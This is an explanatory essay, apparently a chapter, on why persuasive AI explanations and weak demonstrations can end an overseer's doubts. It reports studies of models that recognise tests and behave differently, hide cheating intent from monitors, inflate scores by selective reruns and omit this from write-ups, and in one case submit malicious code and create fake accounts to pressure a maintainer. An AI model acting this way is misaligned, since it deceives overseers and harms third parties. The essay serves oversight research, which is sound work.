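After a conversation, 42% of students switched from the right answer to a wrong one, compared with 17% after a hint that gave only the AI's verdict. This suggests that the conversation did more damage than the verdict alone. But in the mole experiment, the verdict alone accounted for about seven-tenths of the loss. The lay readers in that experiment knew too little to resist a verdict. A student who is 95% sure will usually dismiss a contradiction that comes without an argument, but if there is an argument, the student has to find something wrong with it.

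Two features of the experiment make the 42% less alarming. Jones and colleagues had instructed the assistant, GPT-4.5 in the earlier experiments, to persuade by any means, including false statements. An ordinary assistant that defends its own mistake may be less persuasive. The students' confidence was also a poor guide to the truth, because the researchers had picked questions that people tend to get wrong. In the first two experiments, students got 49% of them right, about the same as guessing. A student who knew this would have been right to doubt even a confident answer.

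### Why arguing back works

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems persuaded people more effectively than professional canvassers and champion debaters across almost 19,000 conversations. The evidence suggested that the AI's advantage came from how much information it could supply quickly. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and message length, experts could match it after coaching.

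GPT-4 first answered the consultants' doubts with more data. Later it also used flattery, which Jones and colleagues found was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. Their finding is a correlation, but it suggests that praising a consultant's sharp question may partly substitute for answering it.

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that the effects found in such studies have not appeared in the real world, even though campaigns and intelligence agencies have strong reasons to use them. This is a fair challenge to forecasts about elections, but it applies less to oversight. Most people can ignore a political message, while an overseer who has asked a question will read the reply because that is her job.

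### Does confidence or a bad record protect people?

Prior confidence partly protects people from being persuaded by an AI. In the second experiment by Jones and colleagues, students never learned the correct answers, and the last question was one they were unsure about (their average confidence was 23%). They adopted the assistant's answer in about 89% of cases. In the third experiment, confident students without feedback adopted it in 38% or 48% of cases, depending on the assistant's record. The two experiments used different students and different rules for choosing the questions, but more confident students were also harder to persuade within the first two experiments.

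Confidence also helped people tell true claims from false ones. On the first question of the first two experiments, where students were confident and knew nothing of the assistant's record, it convinced them 84% of the time when it argued for the truth and 57% when it argued for a falsehood. Being convinced therefore had a likelihood ratio of 0.68, and should have lowered a 50% chance that the assistant was wrong to 40%. On questions where students in the first experiment were unsure, the assistant convinced them slightly more often when its claim was false than when it was true, 82% against 76%. Chance could easily produce that difference, so being convinced gave those students no evidence that the claim was true.

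This is a problem for oversight because people tend to question an AI about things they are unsure about. A reviewer who knows the payment code well has some defence against a bad argument about it, but one who knows only that the tests ran too fast is closer to the students who were unsure.

Learning that the assistant has made errors also protects people, but only partly. In the third experiment, students who had learned that the assistant was wrong four times in a row gave up their correct answer in 21% of conversations, compared with 67% when it had been right each time. In the first experiment, where students were unsure of their answers, they still switched 61% of the time after four exposed errors. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% of students would have switched by chance, given how unsure they were.

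The same feedback was harmful when the assistant had a good record. Students who knew that the assistant had been right four times abandoned a correct answer more often than students who had received equally good advice without learning that it was good. Trusting a source with a perfect record is sensible, but it means that an overseer will be least guarded when a reliable system makes its first serious mistake.

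When nobody told students the answers, the assistant was just as persuasive after four wrong arguments as after four right ones. In the second experiment, students did rate the assistant that had always been wrong as more often incorrect than the one that had always been right, by 4.0 to 3.0 on a seven-point scale. But they still followed it in 89% of cases, compared with 90% for the one that had been right. They seem to have vaguely doubted the assistant in general without applying that doubt to the argument in front of them.

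Liu and colleagues report that Claude's influence faded during the quiz, while the human persuaders' did not. They attribute this to quiz takers discovering that Claude was unreliable. Jones and colleagues saw no such decline when students received no feedback. Their conversations covered only five questions, chosen to be hard, so students had fewer chances to catch the assistant saying something they knew to be false.

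Correcting false claims afterwards can also help. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans talk with a model about a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about. The model argued either for or against the theory and could substantially raise or lower average belief in it. People trusted AI more after it had argued for the conspiracy than after it had argued against it. A later correction reversed the false beliefs, but someone first had to know that the claims were false. In ordinary oversight, the overseer is the person who is supposed to find that out.

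### When a machine's errors have an explanation

An overseer who catches an error will usually want to know why it happened. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003) found that the answer can restore trust in a machine that doesn't deserve it. Students used an automated aid to look for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain. They trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even a reliable one. Students who learned why the aid might err trusted and relied on it more, even when this was unwarranted.

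Knowing what causes errors is useful when it lets people pick out the cases where an error is likely. If a detector confuses shadows with soldiers, its user can discount the alarms it raises in shaded scenes and take the others more seriously. But the explanation doesn't reduce the number of errors, and a user who can't tell which cases it applies to has no reason to rely on the detector more than before. Suppose the coding agent admits that an earlier report was wrong because it mistook a stored result for a new one. The reviewer now has a good reason to distrust its reports on runs that used stored results, but no new reason to trust the rest.

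People may also misjudge whether an AI's error was honest or deliberate. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, the researchers instructed the assistant to mislead students. Students who caught it in four errors rated honest mistakes and deliberate instructions to mislead as about equally likely explanations, at 5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale. An apology is consistent with either explanation. Walsh reports that GPT-4 apologised to the consultants for its errors while presenting them as minor, then kept defending the same recommendation.

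## When does a demonstration settle a doubt?

A demonstration settles a doubt if a faulty system would probably have failed it, so that success is much less likely from a faulty system than from a sound one. An impressive and honest demonstration can still fall far short of this standard.

The coding agent, for example, might have tried to show that its repair worked by placing an order in the shop. Suppose the original fault charged customers twice on 2% of orders. Even if the repair had failed completely, an ordinary order would have a 98% chance of going through correctly, so seeing one succeed would lower the reviewer's estimate of the chance of error only from 57.1% to 56.6%. She would have to watch 149 ordinary orders for an unrepaired shop to have a 95% chance of failing at least once. But if she knew that the fault occurred whenever a customer pressed the payment button twice, she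 would learn more from a single order placed that way than from all 149.

### Successes chosen from many attempts

A system that succeeds 20% of the time has a 67% chance of at least one success in five attempts (1 − 0.8⁵), and a 99% chance in twenty. If its developer shows only a successful attempt, the audience sees what a reliable system would also have produced. The table compares a poor system that works 20% of the time with a good one that works 95% of the time, for a viewer who initially thinks each is equally likely.

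| What the viewer sees | Probability if poor | Probability if good | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the system is poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One success picked from five attempts | 67% | 100% | 0.67 | 40% |
| Success in one attempt announced beforehand | 20% | 95% | 0.21 | 17% |
| Success in three attempts announced beforehand | 0.8% | 86% | 0.009 | 0.9% |

The recording of the success could be identical in the first two rows. The rows differ in how many attempts there were and who chose among them, and a viewer can't learn either from the recording.

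Selection can also inflate a score. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a study by the research group Epoch AI in which two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, tried to invent a new way to improve a language model after its main training. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time. Epoch compared their methods with one that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. After an adjustment for how much its method slowed training, Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Fable 5 achieved no improvement.

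Their write-ups gave a better impression. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, so random variation could make a useless method look good. If the scores of identical runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will average about 1.5 points above their true mean. The models' reasoning showed that they knew this repetition would inflate their results, and Fable 5 admitted there that it was repeating runs just "to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up referred to the repeated runs briefly, for some of the measures but not others, while Sol's left them out entirely.

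The write-ups also barely acknowledged the earlier work behind the new methods, and described the methods at length although they did little. Owen and Bye note that this wasn't directly untrue, so a reader who checked the write-ups sentence by sentence might have found little to object to. She would have learned more by asking how many runs were done or by rerunning the method herself. Owen and Bye leave open whether the models were cheating or confused, but the inflated scores are poor evidence either way.

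Epoch also tested newer models, whose training data probably included the human method. GPT-6 Astra scored highest. It derived its method from a partial reconstruction of the human one but didn't mention this, and while working it searched the code it was given for the human method's name. Its score was a real improvement but poor evidence that it could invent a method, because it already had most of the answer.

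### Cues that nobody noticed

Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic, is the best-known case of a real success with a mistaken explanation. His owner, a retired schoolteacher named Wilhelm von Osten, asked questions, and Hans tapped out the answers with a hoof. In September 1904, a commission led by the psychologist Carl Stumpf, which included a zoo director and a circus manager, found no sign of trickery.

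The commission had good evidence against fraud. Hans could answer strangers when von Osten was absent, which a horse that depended on secret signals from its owner could not have done. But the demonstration did not show that Hans could do arithmetic, because a horse that picked up unintended signals from whoever was asking would also have passed.

Oskar Pfungst, a student of Stumpf's, then devised a test that Hans would fail if he depended on a questioner who knew the answer. Von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that neither man knew the sum. Hans gave the right total in 3 of 31 trials. When Pfungst repeated the trials with questioners who knew the answers, Hans was right in 29 of 31. Hans also did badly when blinders kept him from seeing the questioner.

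Pfungst found that Hans was responding to people's movements. They leaned forward slightly after asking a question and straightened slightly when his taps reached the right number. Pfungst kept making these movements himself even after he knew about them, so even honest experts could cue Hans without meaning to. A larger audience of people who knew the answers would only have supplied more cues. If Hans could add, he wouldn't have needed anyone else to know the answer, so Pfungst varied whether anyone did and kept the arithmetic the same.

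*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of an image classifier that recognised horses. About a fifth of the horse photographs in its data had a photographer's tag in the corner. When the researchers removed the tag, the classifier stopped recognising the horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a car, it classified the car as a horse. Ordinary test scores couldn't reveal that the classifier relied on the tag, because the test photographs came from the same collection and had the same tags.

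### Heat maps from scrambled networks

Developers sometimes respond to doubts about an image classifier by showing a heat map of the parts of the picture that influenced its output. If the colours follow the outline of a bird, a viewer might naturally conclude that the classifier has learned what birds look like.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this inference in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of trained networks (the numbers that store what a network has learned) with random ones, one layer after another, and redrew the heat maps. Random weights contain no information about birds, so a map that depends on what the network has learned should change.

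Some heat-map methods, including Grad-CAM, passed. Others, such as guided backpropagation, produced much the same maps after the scrambling. These methods behaved rather like an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in a picture without any training. The bird's outline appeared on the map because it was in the photograph, so such a map has a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence about what the classifier had learned.

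The check can pass a bad map and fail a good method. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) pointed out that maps consisting of noise pass easily, since one random pattern doesn't resemble another. They also found that scrambling only the upper layers leaves the strongest activity from the lower layers in place, so even a good method may keep producing a similar map. Passing the check therefore doesn't show that a map is correct, though a map that never changes is still useless for judging what the network learned.

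Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. A sparse autoencoder separates a model's internal activity into thousands of features, which a second model is then used to describe in words. Researchers often consider this successful if the descriptions are clear and predict when a feature will be active. Heap and colleagues found that untrained models with random weights got scores similar to those of trained models. The features may partly reflect patterns in the text fed to the model, just as the heat maps reflected outlines in the photograph. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the tool has found something the model learned.

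### Systems that recognise a test

A system that recognises hidden cues that it is being tested can behave well for the examiner and differently afterwards, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions tests. Engineers programmed the cars to do this, but language models can recognise tests without anyone intending it. In *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan*, Gonzales (2026) reports that OpenAI has acknowledged that this ability grows with each generation of models and makes it harder to measure how often they break rules outside the laboratory. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chow (2026) reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models.

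A model can notice a test without changing what it does. Anthropic tried to measure the link between noticing and behaviour for Claude Mythos 5.2 and published the result in the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), investigators with access to the model's internal activity found that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, readers can't tell whether the audit made the model look better or worse than it is.

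*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured the change in a small experiment. The experiment gave Anthropic's models a task with a tempting shortcut, sometimes adding a line that identified the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

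Such a difference would greatly affect how much an examiner could learn from clean runs. If runs are independent, a model with Fable 5.2's rates would complete ten labelled runs without cheating 48% of the time, but ten unlabelled runs only 1.6% of the time. Ten clean runs would therefore be strong evidence of good behaviour if they were unlabelled, but weak evidence if they were labelled.

However, models can also do worse in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study at OpenAI, found this for all six models tested when it compared safety tests with similar situations in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured made a large one. True and false descriptions moved its success rate in opposite directions. This may explain why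 peralice's added line had such an effect on Fable 5.2, since the line mentioned the benchmark and described what it measured.

Bad behaviour in a test needs different treatment from good behaviour. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. AISI (2026) says the attempt caused no real-world harm. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

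Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when, as in this attack, the model seemed to think that nobody real was involved. A model that attacks whenever it convinces itself that it is in a simulation is dangerous, because it can make the same mistake about real people. Good behaviour in a test the model recognises is weaker evidence, because a model that behaves well only when it notices a test would behave the same way.

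### When the warning sign disappears

Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when researchers replayed the incident. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this reflects improved training or greater awareness of being tested. Both explanations fit the lower attack rate in the test, so that result can't show which is correct.

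The same problem arises after many repairs. When a developer changes something and a warning sign disappears, the change may have removed the cause or only hidden it. Suppose the coding agent altered a setting and the next test run took the usual twelve minutes. The reviewer would lose her reason for doubt, but the run might not have tested the repaired code at all, and the shop might still charge customers twice.

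*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at OpenAI in which a model being trained on coding tasks learned to cheat. It often stated its intention openly in its reasoning trace, so a second model that read the traces could catch it. When the researchers trained the first model not to express such intentions, its traces looked cleaner, but under strong training pressure it still cheated at a significant rate while hiding its intent. Someone who judged the training by the traces alone would have thought it worked.

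An overseer can also dismiss a warning by explaining it away. On another set of tasks, an automated grader marked some of Fable 5.2's runs as cheating. peralice skimmed the runs and at first thought the grader was faulty, based on the model's description of its work. A cheating model could easily give such a description, yet it nearly ended the doubt. Comparing the description with the code resolved it. The numbers in the code were slightly different from those the model had described, and the difference mattered.

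Developers can check whether a test result reflects a repair by running the same test on the old code and the new. If a test for double charging fails on the old code and passes on the new, the change has affected the fault. If it passes on both, its likelihood ratio is close to 1, and the pass gives the reviewer no reason to think the repair worked.

### Proofs checked by a machine

Machine proof checking is one of the few forms of demonstration that almost always catch a faulty argument. Lean, the proof checker mathematicians use most, requires both the theorem and its proof to be written as computer code. It accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from results already proved. Lean's developers have had to fix a bug that affected this guarantee, but a fluent style doesn't help a bad step get accepted.

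In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts on 372 problems, written by an unreleased model, and withdrew three of them a day later. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error in one manuscript invalidated its argument and the construction used by the other two. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of these three did. A sign error is easy to miss in a long argument, but Lean would have rejected a step that depended on it. The three withdrawals don't give an error rate for the release, because hardly anyone had had time to read the rest.

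A checked proof settles whether the theorem in the code follows, but not whether it is the theorem its author had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. An easy mistake is to state this in Lean for all natural numbers, which makes it false because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

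That mistake would soon come to light, because nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is harder to notice, since it can have a valid proof. Of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's release that had Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main result. The main theorem of one paper is Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question from 1960, but the Lean code proves only a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw the paper and the code side by side could easily assume that Lean had checked it.

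Comparing the two statements is usually quick for an expert, but not always. The company Axiom used AI to produce a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The definitions needed to understand its statement take up around 5,600 lines, in a code library also generated by AI. The Xena post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important definitions, and thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system could prove it. The proof counts as evidence because a slip in the definitions would often make the theorem false, and so impossible to prove. It gives less protection against a slip that makes the theorem easier to prove.

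Someone also has to run the check. When Anthropic produced 13 million lines of Lean code proving Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked the same author to look at them. The author's computer ran out of memory, and the author told Anthropic that nobody could judge the code until it had compiled, meaning that Lean had processed it without errors. Anthropic then lent the author a machine with 96 processor cores, and the code compiled. For many papers in OpenAI's release, nobody had run all these checks by November, although the author saw no reason to expect failures.

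A proof could give the reviewer similar assurance about the payment code, as long as she read what it proved. It might prove that the code charges each order number only once. But if pressing the button twice creates two order numbers, the shop would still charge the customer twice.

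## Why does weak evidence feel like an answer?

Weak evidence probably feels like an answer because people judge an explanation partly by how easily they can follow it, and a false explanation can be as easy to follow as a true one. Psychologists, philosophers and economists have proposed more specific causes, many of them before language models existed. Experiments with AI outputs support two of these fairly well. Longer explanations raise people's confidence, and people accept more errors when checking takes more work. Some evidence also suggests that training a model on human approval makes its errors more convincing. Most of the other causes are inferred from research that did not involve AI.

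### Explaining and understanding

Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed experiments in which people explained why something might be true, or imagined that it was. This generally made them more confident that it was true. Koehler argues that a person who explains a hypothesis temporarily assumes it is true, and that this assumption affects how she sees the problem, what evidence she looks for and how she interprets that evidence.

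Something similar could happen to the reviewer who asked about the forty-second test run. To follow the agent's reply, she has to picture a test tool that finds unchanged code and reuses the stored results, and while she does, she isn't picturing a tool that mistakes the repaired code for unchanged code. This effect on her is an inference, because the people in Koehler's experiments came up with explanations themselves, while she only reads one. In the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they read arguments on both sides than when they read only arguments in favour. That result is consistent with the inference, but the opposing arguments may also have contained useful information.

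People also overestimate how well they understand things. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zippers and flush toilets. They then tried to explain in writing, step by step, how some of the devices work, and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell because the attempt exposed gaps they hadn't noticed. Rozenblit and Keil call this the illusion of explanatory depth.

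The reviewer could have the same illusion about caching. She knows test tools reuse results, so she feels she understands why the run was short. She may have no idea how the tool decides that a piece of code hasn't changed, which is where the mistake could be. The closest evidence with AI outputs again comes from the exam experiment, where people felt a reasoning trace had helped them understand wrong answers nearly as often as right ones. But Palod and colleagues didn't ask them to reproduce the reasoning, so nobody knows whether they understood less than they thought.

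### Empty reasons and long ones

In an experiment by Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz (1978), a researcher asked to go ahead of people who were about to use a photocopier. The table shows how many agreed.

| Reason given | Five pages to copy | Twenty pages to copy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| "Because I have to make copies" | 93% | 24% |
| "Because I'm in a rush" | 94% | 42% |

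Everyone at a photocopier has to make copies, so the second reason contains no information. It worked as well as a real reason when the favour was small but had no effect when the favour was larger. The last column suggests that people pay more attention to reasons when more is at stake, although writers often cite the experiment to show that any reason will do. The experiment also tested whether people would let a stranger go first, which is different from believing what the stranger says.

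Researchers have tried empty reasons with AI systems too. *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2019 finding by Eiband and colleagues that "placebic" explanations, which convey no information, can affect trust about as much as real ones. Spillner and colleagues then tested whether such explanations change decisions. They asked 80 people to guess whether songs had come first or last in the Eurovision Song Contest, showed them an AI's predictions, and let them change their guesses. Half of the participants also saw explanations. To make these, the researchers had picked a random line from the lyrics and asked ChatGPT to use it to explain the prediction. ChatGPT had explained both a victory and a defeat for every song, so having an explanation was no evidence that a prediction was right.

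The explanations did not make people more likely to accept the AI's wrong answers. When the AI wrongly contradicted a correct guess, people switched to its answer 7% of the time with an explanation and 9% without one. Participants with explanations reported slightly more trust in the AI, but only 31 of the 80 completed that questionnaire. The groups also differed from the start, since the participants who would later see explanations spent longer on their first guesses and got more of them right. The study is too small to show that empty reasons are harmless, but it does show that people can call an explanation plausible without acting on it. Most of those who commented called the explanations plausible, and none of them remarked that some explanations praised the singer's delivery, although the AI had supposedly seen only the lyrics, title, artist and country.

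The evidence about length is better. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people how likely a language model's answers to exam and trivia questions were to be right. Some answers came with a long explanation, some with a short one, and some with only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". For GPT-3.5, these were typically 115, 34 and 9 words long. Longer explanations made people more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. For a right answer and a wrong one picked at random, the chance that people were more confident in the right one was 54% with long explanations and 57% with only the statement. Guessing would give 50%.

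Both figures are low partly because the researchers assigned confident and hesitant wording without regard to whether the answer was right. In another experiment, where the models' explanations were in their usual style, the figure was 59% to 60%. Using the models' internal probabilities, which people didn't see, would have given 75% to 78%. Those probabilities therefore contained a good deal of information about likely errors that readers couldn't get from the explanations.

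This is direct evidence that longer explanations make people more confident without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues did not compare smooth and clumsy texts of the same length, so the result isn't evidence about fluency. They also did not record any doubts people had before seeing the explanation.

### Clarity as a signal to stop

Nobody has time to pursue every question to the end, so people need a quick way to decide that they have thought enough. In *The Seductions of Clarity*, the philosopher Nguyen (2021) suggests that they use the feeling of clarity for this. On this account, people take confusion as a reason to keep investigating and clarity as a reason to move on.

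The method often works because clarity often accompanies real understanding. A person who understands something can categorize new cases, see how its parts connect, and come up with explanations and pass them on. But an idea can make all of this feel easy without being true, and people who don't care about accuracy are freer to design ideas that feel this way.

The caching story gives the reviewer a category for the short run, connects the run to something she already knows, and is simple enough to repeat to a colleague in one sentence. On Nguyen's account, she would then turn to other work without feeling that she had skipped a step.

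Nguyen's main examples are conspiracy theories and bureaucracies' numerical targets, so applying the argument to AI is an inference. But the argument doesn't require anyone to intend the effect. An environment can exploit a weakness by accident, just as, in Nguyen's example, an excellent pastry shop works against healthy eating. A model that has learned to write clear answers could similarly end an overseer's doubts without anyone intending it. Nie (2024) goes further in *The dark side of clarity*, arguing that a clear experience can sometimes compel belief. If so, knowing about the danger may not be enough to escape it.

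Nguyen calls the central claim a supposition, which the argument can make plausible but not prove. In the mole experiment, people without medical training found vague explanations more convincing, which fits poorly with a simple version of the claim. Vague texts might still feel clear if they give readers nothing to puzzle over, but researchers would have to measure that feeling of clarity to find out.

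### Believing by default

Ordinary trust may be another cause. Levine (2014) argues in *Truth-Default Theory (TDT)* that people tend to believe what others tell them, and that this tendency is adaptive. Most of what people say to each other is honest, so a person who demanded proof of everything would lose a great deal and catch few lies.

According to the theory, people become suspicious only in response to a trigger. The speaker may have an obvious motive to lie, act in a way that seems dishonest, or tell an incoherent story. The story may also conflict with known facts, or a third person may give a warning. If the trigger is strong enough, the listener stops believing by default and looks for evidence. She concludes that the speaker lied only if the evidence passes a second threshold. Otherwise, she may stay suspicious or return to belief. Returning to belief is easy because it requires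 no new evidence, whereas a fair accusation does.

In the running example, the reviewer began to doubt the agent's report because it conflicted with the usual length of a test run. The agent's reply removes that conflict, and she has no grounds for calling the agent a liar, so she goes back to believing it. But she needed to know whether the report was wrong, and an honest agent can be mistaken about its own tests. Evidence far too weak to prove that the agent lied may still be ample reason to run the tests again.

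Levine developed the theory for communication between people, and it is not known whether it also applies to how overseers treat an AI's replies. It fits the students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues who vaguely distrusted an assistant but followed its next argument anyway. However, those students were also unsure of their own answers, and that alone could explain why they followed the argument.

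### The cost of checking

A person can also drop a doubt that still feels unanswered, because checking is too much trouble. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this idea in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

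In small mazes, which people could easily solve themselves, the highlighted route did not change how many wrong suggestions they accepted. In the largest mazes, it reduced that number. Directions in words, such as "left, left, up, right", were no better than the suggestion alone, because people had to trace them through the maze. When the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, but only 15 people saw this version. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

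This is good evidence that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit. It is also evidence against the view that any explanation adds trust, since people accepted no more wrong suggestions with written directions than with no explanation. But the maze differs from the caching story because a wrong suggestion could not come with an unbroken route, so a reader could resolve the doubt by following the line to the exit. Making the caching story easier to read would not help the reviewer resolve the doubt, because it reads the same whether the repair works or not.

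The cost of checking AI outputs becomes a greater problem as AI improves. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes an argument by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who study business operations. They argue that when an AI rarely fails, its checkers spend nearly all their effort on correct outputs, so an employer has to pay more and more to keep them vigilant. A company might reasonably prefer a less reliable AI that keeps its staff engaged, or accept occasional failures and stop checking.

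Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, put this into a general form. Suppose that the AI is wrong with probability *p*, and that a reviewer who makes effort *e* catches a share *q*(*e*) of its errors. The final output is then right with probability

1 − *p* × (1 − *q*(*e*))

If the reviewer earns a fixed bonus for each correct output, extra effort raises her expected pay in proportion to the error rate, *p*. When the error rate falls to a tenth of its previous value, the bonus has to be ten times as large to produce the same effort. Yin and colleagues prove that no payment scheme based only on accuracy entirely avoids this problem, though the necessary payment may grow much more slowly under cleverer schemes.

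The calculation assumes that reviewers know how reliable the AI is. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) finds that when workers misjudge this, their misjudgement helps determine whether a better AI leads to better joint results. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people made less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. Less effort doesn't always mean too much trust, though. The same people gave the AI's predictions too little weight overall, mainly because they overrated their own information.

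The effort of checking explains why people don't doubt an output in the first place better than it explains why they drop doubts they already have. Suppose a check takes a reviewer $2 worth of effort and catches every error, and she earns a bonus only if the final output is right. With no warning sign and a 10% chance of error, checking is worthwhile only if the bonus is at least $20. At a 0.1% chance, the bonus would have to be at least $2,000. But the short test run raised the chance of error to 57%, so a bonus of about $3.50 is enough to make checking worthwhile.

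The agent's reply should lower her estimate of the chance of error only to 53%, which barely changes the calculation. If the reply instead convinces her that the chance is 5%, the bonus would have to be $40 to make checking worthwhile. With a $20 bonus, she would check in the first case and approve without checking in the second. She would be weighing the cost sensibly both times, but the second time she would be relying on an estimate that the reply had made far too low.

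### Training that rewards convincing errors

An explanation may also be convincing because of how developers trained the model that wrote it. In a common method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and developers then train the first model to produce outputs with higher predicted ratings. This can reinforce errors that look right to the raters.

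In the best-known early test of this, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*) trained small models on two tasks. On QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages, evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the model had chosen the right answer. On APPS, a set of programming problems, evaluators had ten minutes and could run the code. The table shows how often evaluators accepted the model's outputs on problems it got wrong both before and after training.

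| Task | What the training rewarded | Before | After | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Predicted approval of arguments on this task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
| QuALITY | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
| APPS | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

Overall approval rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 points respectively, while the models' accuracy barely changed. Combined with the evaluators' published error rates, these figures imply that nearly all the extra approvals went to wrong outputs. With the first reward, people approved fewer right outputs. Training the models therefore made evaluators worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones, as well as more willing to approve.

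The evaluators used the full three minutes on QuALITY with both versions of the model, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained one (558 seconds against 540). This counts against the simplest explanation based on effort, in which people accept errors because they stop trying. However, the same effort may have achieved less, since the trained model wrote more tangled programs. On QuALITY, the evaluators also accepted more wrong answers from the trained model with complete confidence, which suggests that they were persuaded and hadn't merely given up. The confidence ratings are only rough evidence, because the payments discouraged people from saying they were unsure.

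The programming result depends less on persuasion than the paper's title suggests. Training rewarded the model for passing simple tests, which the researchers chose because evaluators tended to write similar ones. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test that the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program. Any developer who rewards code for passing a weak check should expect similar results. Models that Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness misled people far less often, so the cause was probably the flawed reward rather than training in general.

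These measurements are now mainly of historical interest, because the models had about seven billion parameters and were weak even for 2024. Later work supports parts of the account. In the OpenAI experiment by Baker and colleagues, a model learned to hide its intention to cheat, which showed that training against an AI monitor can also select for errors that the monitor misses. Tu and colleagues found that AI judges accepted most of a much larger model's wrong answers after reading its reasoning, but did not test whether training on approval was the reason.

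### Learning from a wrong explanation

A wrong explanation could also make a reader worse at judging later cases. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) asked 160 people to identify the architectural style of buildings, first alone, then with help from GPT-4o, then alone again. A control group had no help. The AI always named the right style, but the explanations it gave some participants attributed features to the wrong style.

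| Help received | Accuracy with help | Accuracy alone afterwards | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Right answer only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Right answer, right explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Right answer, wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

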